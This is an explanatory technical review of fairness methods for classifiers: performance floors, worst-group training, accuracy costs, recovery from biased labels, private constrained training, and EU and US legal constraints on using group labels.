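Later studies have found levelling down in other settings. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a test where adjusting thresholds for equalised odds lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every subgroup. Equalised odds makes this likely because each group can reach only certain combinations of true and false positive rates, and all groups must share one that is within reach of the group that is hardest to classify. Equal opportunity is less restrictive because it lets group B reach a higher true positive rate by accepting more false positives.

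*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system improved the settlement's measures of compliance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. In a simulation of an ad platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness constraint could leave users worse off without helping any group. Requiring the platform to show as many of these ads as before prevented this and shifted the burden from users to the platform. These studies concern exposure to ads, not TPRs, but the same remedy applies to classifiers, which can be trained to hold the total benefit fixed while limiting the gap.

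In medical imaging, Jones and colleagues describe a shift away from equal rates and towards the best possible performance for every group.

### One-sided limits

The two-sided constraint also penalises a group for doing too well. Dropping that half leaves

φ − φ_g ≤ ν for every group g

where φ is the overall TPR and φ_g is the group's. This helps when there are many groups. If a small group has a TPR of 0.97 and the overall rate is 0.86, the two-sided limit would force the group down to about 0.91, while the one-sided limit leaves it alone. The price is that the gap can reverse, as it did in the Adult experiment.

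In the two-group example, however, the one-sided limit still allows levelling down. Lowering group A's TPR to 0.7625 pulls the overall rate down to 0.75, so the classifier meets the limit with group B's TPR still at 0.70. To prevent this, the limit has to use a reference that the classifier cannot lower.

### Minimum performance floors

A floor is such a limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose what they call minimum rate constraints, which require each group's rate to reach a set level. In the example, an engineer could require

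φ_A ≥ 0.90 and φ_B ≥ 0.8375

which rules out levelling down and demands the improvement in group B. Constrained training can enforce these floors with the usual multipliers. Under the deviation limit, B's multiplier raised the weight on B's positives to 1 + 12λ_B and cut the weight on A's to 1 − 3λ_B. Under the floor, the weights are 1 + 15λ_B and 1, so training never gains by missing A's positives. Group A still needs its own floor, because a small model that concentrates on B may get worse at recognising A's cases.

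Mittelstadt and colleagues tested floors on the Adult dataset by giving each group its own threshold. As they raised the minimum rate of positive predictions, women's rate climbed until it matched men's, and then both rose together. At the same gap, floors usually gave lower accuracy than ordinary fairness constraints, because floors rule out lowering the better-served group's rate, which loses less accuracy. But raising women's rate only to the level it reached under ordinary demographic parity, while leaving men's rate unchanged, kept more accuracy than demographic parity did. These results come from training data and concern positive predictions and true negative rates. They report similar behaviour for true positive rates, but from a frontier with fewer than ten points.

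Floors on TPR don't limit the gap between groups. If A's TPR rises to 0.98 while B's stays at 0.8375, both groups still meet their floors, but the gap is 14 points. Someone also has to justify each floor. A classifier that flags everybody meets any floor on TPR. A cap on false positives prevents this, but it may be impossible to meet both limits. The hospital then needs better data or better tests for group B.

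### Minimising the worst group's error

Worst-group training needs no chosen number. It looks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, which is the same as minimising a bound t subject to error_g ≤ t for every group. The Lagrangian is

t + Σ λ_g × (error_g − t) = t × (1 − Σ λ_g) + Σ λ_g × error_g

Since t is free to vary, the multipliers must sum to 1 at the solution. The objective then becomes a weighted average of the groups' errors, with weight shifting towards the worst-served group. No weight can be negative, so raising a group's error never improves the objective by itself.

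Worst-group training also minimizes only the error of the worst-served group. In the earlier example with Blue and Red patients, it rates errors of 15% and 25% as better than errors of 10% and 30%, however few Red patients there are. It also rates 15% and 25% error for Blue patients as equally good, as long as Red patients stay at 25%. The measure has to be error rather than TPR because, as Zietlow and colleagues point out, a classifier that always answers yes has the highest possible minimum TPR.

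Zietlow and colleagues tried a version of this on CelebA. After each training step, they found the worst-performing group on separate images, generated new synthetic pictures of that group and added them to the training data. The figures are averages over 32 attributes, in percentages for accuracy and points for the gap between men and women:

| Groups and training images | Training | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | TPR gap |
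|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10,000 | Ordinary | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| | With added images | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Gender and true label, 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| | With added images | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

In the first test, accuracy rose slightly and the TPR gap widened, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the less accurate model. The second test treats positives and negatives as separate groups, so each group's accuracy is its true positive or true negative rate. The worst group's accuracy rose by more than six points and the gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Adding synthetic images without targeting the worst group did almost as well in the first test but barely helped in the second with the full data.

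Worst-group figures are easy to misread when there are many small groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* warns that the worst group before a correction is often not the worst group afterwards, so an improved worst-group figure does not show that any particular group improved. Reporting every group's rate before and after the correction avoids this problem.

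### Must accuracy fall?

If the training data represent the population the model will serve, a constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules out some classifiers. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, estimated how much equalised odds lowers that accuracy. They described a classifier with four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates for each of two groups. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the four, so finding the best values for any allowed gap is an easy convex problem. They also required that neither overall accuracy nor either group's accuracy exceed what ordinary training achieves.

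Along the resulting frontier, accuracy hardly fell as the limit tightened. Chai and colleagues conclude that equalised odds does not inherently reduce accuracy. But the frontier is an upper bound, and a real classifier may not be able to reach it.

The running example shows why. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.10 in group A and 0.05 in group B, and the classifier is right about 90% of each group. True positive and true negative rates of 0.90 in both groups would also give 90% accuracy in each, so the bound allows the gap to be closed without losing accuracy. To reach those rates, the classifier would have to find 40 more positives in B with only 40 more false alarms. If it already flags everyone with at least a 50% chance of being positive, the people it has not flagged have lower chances, so any 80 of them will on average include fewer than 40 positives.

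The methods that Chai and colleagues tested did lose accuracy. All six adjust a trained model's outputs or retrain its last layer, including their own method, which gives each group its own offset. The gap here adds the differences in true and false positive rates:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary gap | Accuracy of the six methods | Gap of the six methods | Estimated loss at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
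| COMPAS | 65.6% | 38.9 | 62.3–63.9% | 1.0–9.9 | 1.3 |
| Adult | 85.2% | 20.7 | 82.1–83.5% | 3.0–10.8 | 4.4 |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 26.4 | 79.6–81.7% | 3.0–12.3 | 2.9 |

The losses range from one to just over three percentage points. The last column comes from a formula for the new method that assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread in every group. It suggests that closing the last few points of the gap on Adult causes a large loss.

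Chai and colleagues did not analyse equal opportunity separately. Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds also has equal TPRs, so the best accuracy under equal opportunity is at least as high as under equalised odds. One to three points is therefore a cautious estimate of the accuracy loss under equal opportunity on these datasets, provided the method finds a good solution.

### When the labels are biased

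All these figures measure accuracy against recorded labels. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, a constraint can lower measured accuracy while making the classifier more accurate on the true labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels.

Take 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The best possible classifier accepts half of each group and is right about 80% of the people it accepts and 80% of those it rejects. Now suppose the people who labelled the data recorded 60% of B's positives as negatives, at random. Among the 500 people in B whom the best classifier accepts, the records show only 160 positives and 340 negatives. Ordinary training therefore learns to reject everyone in B:

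| Classifier | Recorded TPR in A | Recorded TPR in B | Errors on recorded labels | Errors on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in A, rejects all of B | 0.80 | 0 | 600 | 900 |
| Best in both groups | 0.80 | 0.80 | 780 | 600 |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Accepts everyone | 1 | 1 | 1,800 | 1,500 |

The first classifier violates equal opportunity. Of the classifiers that satisfy it, the second makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. Switching from the first to the second raises true accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 80% to 74%. A test set with the same mislabelling would therefore show a drop in accuracy even though the predictions had improved.

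The method works because random mislabelling reduces the number of recorded positives in B without changing the share of them that the best classifier accepts. Equalised odds excludes the best classifier because its recorded false positive rate is 0.425 in B and 0.20 in A. The rate is higher in B because many of the positives it accepts there are mislabelled as negatives, so they count as false positives. Reweighting B's positives works when mislabelling is the only problem, but it can fail when the data also leave out some of B's members.

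For mislabelling alone, recovery requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, e is the best classifier's error rate and m is the share of B's positives that the records get wrong. In the example the left side is 0.28. If the groups were the same size and the records missed 90% of B's positives, it would be −0.12, and training would prefer to reject everyone. The proof also assumes unlimited data, a classifier that can treat the groups differently, and groups that truly have the same share of positives and the same error rate under the best classifier.

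In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. They extended the result to errors that vary from person to person, and to any type of model whose best classifier is already fair and does not change when the data shift slightly. If the bias repeats and removes some of B's negatives each time, recovery eventually becomes impossible. They acknowledge that these models of bias are too simple to represent real historical data faithfully.

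The assumption that the groups have equal true shares of positives is hard to check. In the running example, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are recorded as positive. The true shares may differ, or both may be 40%, with half of B's positives mislabelled as negative. A hospital cannot tell which from the recorded shares alone. It would need outside evidence, such as second readings of a random sample of B's scans that were labelled negative.

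Mislabelling is a worse problem when it isn't random. If doctors mostly overlook mild disease in group B, the group's recorded positives are mainly severe cases, which are easier to detect. The classifier can then have the same recorded TPR in both groups and still miss most of B's mild cases.

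## Retraining, group labels and the law

A hospital that buys its X-ray classifier usually cannot retrain it, and it may have no record of its patients' race. Limits like these often rule methods out before anyone compares their accuracy. Every method needs group labels for some people, if only to check the result, but the other requirements differ:

| Method | Access needed | Group labels for fitting | Task labels for fitting | Group at prediction time |
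|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training, penalties, rebalancing | The whole training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained training of a final layer | Representations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nullspace projection (INLP) | Representations | Yes | Only to refit the final layer | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A team that trains its own model

This team can use any method in the table. Multipliers add only a few per cent to the computing time of a run, so obtaining labels is usually the larger burden. To limit gaps in true positive rates (TPRs), the team needs examples of people whose group and diagnosis it knows. These can be a subset of the training data, because the loss can use every example while the constraints use only the labelled ones. But the subset can't be small. If the hospital in the running example knew the group of only 300 of its 3,000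 patients, about 20 of them would be positives from group B, too few to check a five-point limit.

A team that supplies an encoder to others could also train it for fairness before handing it over. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trained an encoder and a classifier together with a fairness penalty, then froze the encoder and replaced the classifier with a new one fitted without a fairness term. The new classifier kept 98.4% of the reduction in the TPR gap on tweets and 92.2% on biographies. This is encouraging for customers with the same task and similar data, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap for other tasks or populations.

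### A team that can reach only frozen representations

Here the team can send in its own examples and get vectors back, but it cannot change the network. Projection still works, and so does constrained training of the final layer alone. The team computes each example's vector once and treats the vectors as an ordinary dataset. With BERT's 768-number vectors, a linear layer for a yes-or-no task has 769 parameters, compared with about 110 million in the smaller version of BERT.

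Several earlier difficulties shrink as a result. The guarantees for the two-player game apply to a linear layer trained with a hinge loss. Each fit is quick, so running 50 rounds of the reduction method is practical. A stochastic classifier consists of a few lists of 769 numbers instead of several networks. The small layer is also less able to memorise its training sample.

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, tested this approach with fixed penalties. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, of which only 1% showed blond men. Its accuracy was 95% on average but 27% for the worst-served combination of gender and hair colour. To test whether the frozen vectors still held the necessary information, they refitted the last layer on 428 images showing only hair, with equal numbers from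 each combination. On other hair-only images, the worst group's accuracy was 86%. Removing the distracting background and face may explain part of the improvement, but the network had clearly learned to recognise hair colour.

Mao and colleagues then compared fairness penalties on the last layer with fairness penalties on the whole network. The last-layer versions were fairer on test data, and their fairness worsened less between training and testing. However, refitting the last layer with the penalties gave lower accuracy than refitting it without them. They did not test learned multipliers.

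*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) compared debiasing only the last layer with debiasing the last several. On celebrity photographs, debiasing only the last layer gave a smaller gap on one measure (0.052 against 0.290) but lower accuracy (64.1% against 66.8%). Training a small model can still be difficult, since the constrained training that failed to converge on the 28 occupations also used a frozen encoder.

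Projection has a practical advantage over a TPR constraint because it doesn't need group labels and task labels for the same people. A team can learn the group directions from one set of people and refit the final layer on another. But if nobody in the data has both labels, the team can't measure whether the TPR gap has closed.

The final layer cannot recover information that the encoder discarded. If an encoder gives group B's sick and healthy patients nearly the same vectors, a constraint can close the gap only by causing more false alarms in B or more missed cases in A.

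### A team that sees only outputs

This team cannot use projection or retraining. If it has the classifier's scores, it can set a threshold for each group, provided it knows the group of every new person. Closing the gap causes many more errors if the team has only yes-or-no answers.

A team with its own information about each case can also train a small constrained classifier that takes the supplier's score as one input and, for example, the patient's symptoms as others. This classifier does not need the patient's group at prediction time, and it may use relevant information that the score missed. If the score is the only input, the classifier can do little more than move one threshold for everyone.

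### The difficulty of collecting group labels

Limiting a performance gap between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and legal and ethical rules often restrict the use of that information. Tran and colleagues give the example of US lenders, who by law cannot use racial identifiers when developing credit-scoring models. Even where collecting group labels is legal, some people decline to disclose theirs. If they differ from the people who do, a limit that holds for those who disclosed may not hold for the rest.

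Intersectional groups make this harder, because each person needs a label for every attribute. For their hate speech test, Subramanian and colleagues kept only tweets whose authors had all four labels. For the biographies, they inferred whether people lived in a wealthy country from places and institutions named in the first sentence. They checked over 200 of these labels by hand and found 93% correct. Labeling errors can make a measured gap smaller than the true one.

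### Protecting group labels with differential privacy

A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, including their group. Tran and colleagues therefore combine the multiplier method with differential privacy, which limits how much a result can depend on any one person. They protect each person's group label. If two datasets differ in one label, then for any set R of possible results:

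Pr(result in R with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in R with the other) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, changing one person's label can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Both players in the game use group labels, so both updates need protection:

1. In the model's update, the method caps each person's contribution to the group part of the constraint gradient, which is called clipping, and adds random noise. The gradient of the ordinary loss needs no clipping because it does not depend on group labels.
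2. In the multipliers' update, the method clips each person's contribution to the measured violations and adds noise to them.

The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, so it depends on the smallest group. Tran and colleagues prove that changing one label can change the measured violations by at most

√2 × C / (n − 1)

where C is the clipping limit and n is the size of the smallest group. For a TPR limit in the running example, C is 1 and n is group B's 200 positives, so the bound is about 0.007. With ε just below 1 and δ = 0.00001, one multiplier update needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.75 times this bound, or 0.034. With 20 positives, the noise would be about 0.35, seven times a tolerance of 0.05. Training makes many updates, and each one uses up some privacy, so the noise per update has to be larger still. If only half the people report their group, the bound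 doubles.

Tran and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Cummings and colleagues that, when δ is zero, no differentially private classifier can have exactly equal true positive rates across groups and be more accurate than one that always makes the same prediction. A private version of constrained training must therefore allow some gap between the groups' rates.

If only the group label is protected, an attacker may still identify someone from their other attributes or infer their group from them. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, protect the whole record. For each batch, they sum the model's predicted probabilities by group and class, then add noise to the totals. They compute both the constraint gradients and the violations from these noisy totals, so updating the multipliers causes no extra privacy loss. The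 engineer can still set the largest allowed gap directly.

With ε = 1, their network of 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy on celebrity photographs, compared with 95% for a non-private network. Its rates of positive predictions differed by 10 percentage points between groups. Private logistic regression on large tables sometimes came close to the accuracy of the non-private version. When Yaghini and colleagues required a miss rate of zero on the Adult census data, tight clipping kept the model from meeting the limit even without noise.

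### EU law: permission to process sensitive data

Differential privacy hides individual labels, but it does not give anyone the right to collect them. In the EU, the AI Act grants a limited right to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Under Article 10(5), this right covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the right to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

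Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that trains a classifier for its own use is therefore normally a provider, and one that buys a classifier is a deployer.

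The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation puts technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them gain access.
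- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Constrained training and projection fit these conditions fairly well, because the team can delete the labels after fitting and checking the model. Group thresholds require each new person's group for as long as the classifier is in use, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. The ban on sharing prevents a hospital that uses someone else's encoder from sending its patients' ethnicity to the supplier for retraining, but the hospital could train a constrained final layer itself.

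Article 4a covers the special categories of data in EU data protection law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, so a hospital that wants to limit a classifier's performance gap between women and men does not need Article 4a to use the group labels. Ordinary data protection rules still apply.

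The permission already applies, but the duties it supports start later. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias and take measures against it from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The extended permission creates no duty to detect or correct bias.

It is still unclear how regulators will apply "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities recommended that standard in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text uses it. A hospital might have to show, for instance, that it could not have closed the gap with synthetic data. Article 4a permits only the processing of data. Equality law separately governs whether an organisation may then apply different thresholds to different ethnic groups.

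### US law: disparate treatment and disparate impact

Under US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. A classifier with a large TPR gap may have a disparate impact, but some ways of closing the gap may amount to disparate treatment.

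This objection applies most directly to group thresholds. With the earlier thresholds of 0.615 in group A and 0.286 in group B, two people who each have a 40% chance of being positive are classified differently because of their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

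Constrained training uses group labels only while fitting the model, so a single constrained model gives two people with identical inputs the same answer. This supports the view that it treats them alike, but Lohaus and Kleindessner give a reason to doubt it. They built a classifier with one output for the label and another for the group, and used the group output to adjust the label output. Although it explicitly relied on group, this classifier reproduced the behaviour of networks trained for demographic parity. Adding the group output to a fair network could also recover the unconstrained predictions.

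A court could conclude that such a network implicitly applies group thresholds. The evidence comes from demographic parity and from photographs of faces, where a network can easily recognise gender, so it may not apply to a TPR limit on tabular data. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of tests by group, but whether that covers changes made during training is unsettled. Projection is easier to defend, because it aims to stop the classifier from using group membership. But it still uses group labels during development, and it may leave the disparate impact in place.

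Federal agencies have meanwhile stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave them up in August 2026. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) describes this as bringing the FTC into line with other agencies. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the FTC's argument that these cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The same argument could count against constrained training when the groups are racial.

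The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Workers could still sue over disparate impact if the guidelines were withdrawn, because the 1991 Act wrote it into employment law.

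Lending law is less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for one of the organisations representing them. It was the second lawsuit over the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

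A US company may face private claims of disparate impact if it leaves a gap in place, or a claim of disparate treatment if it uses race to close the gap. Where the law allows the company to collect group labels, using them only to measure the gap carries less risk of a disparate treatment claim, but the measurements could become evidence in a disparate impact case.
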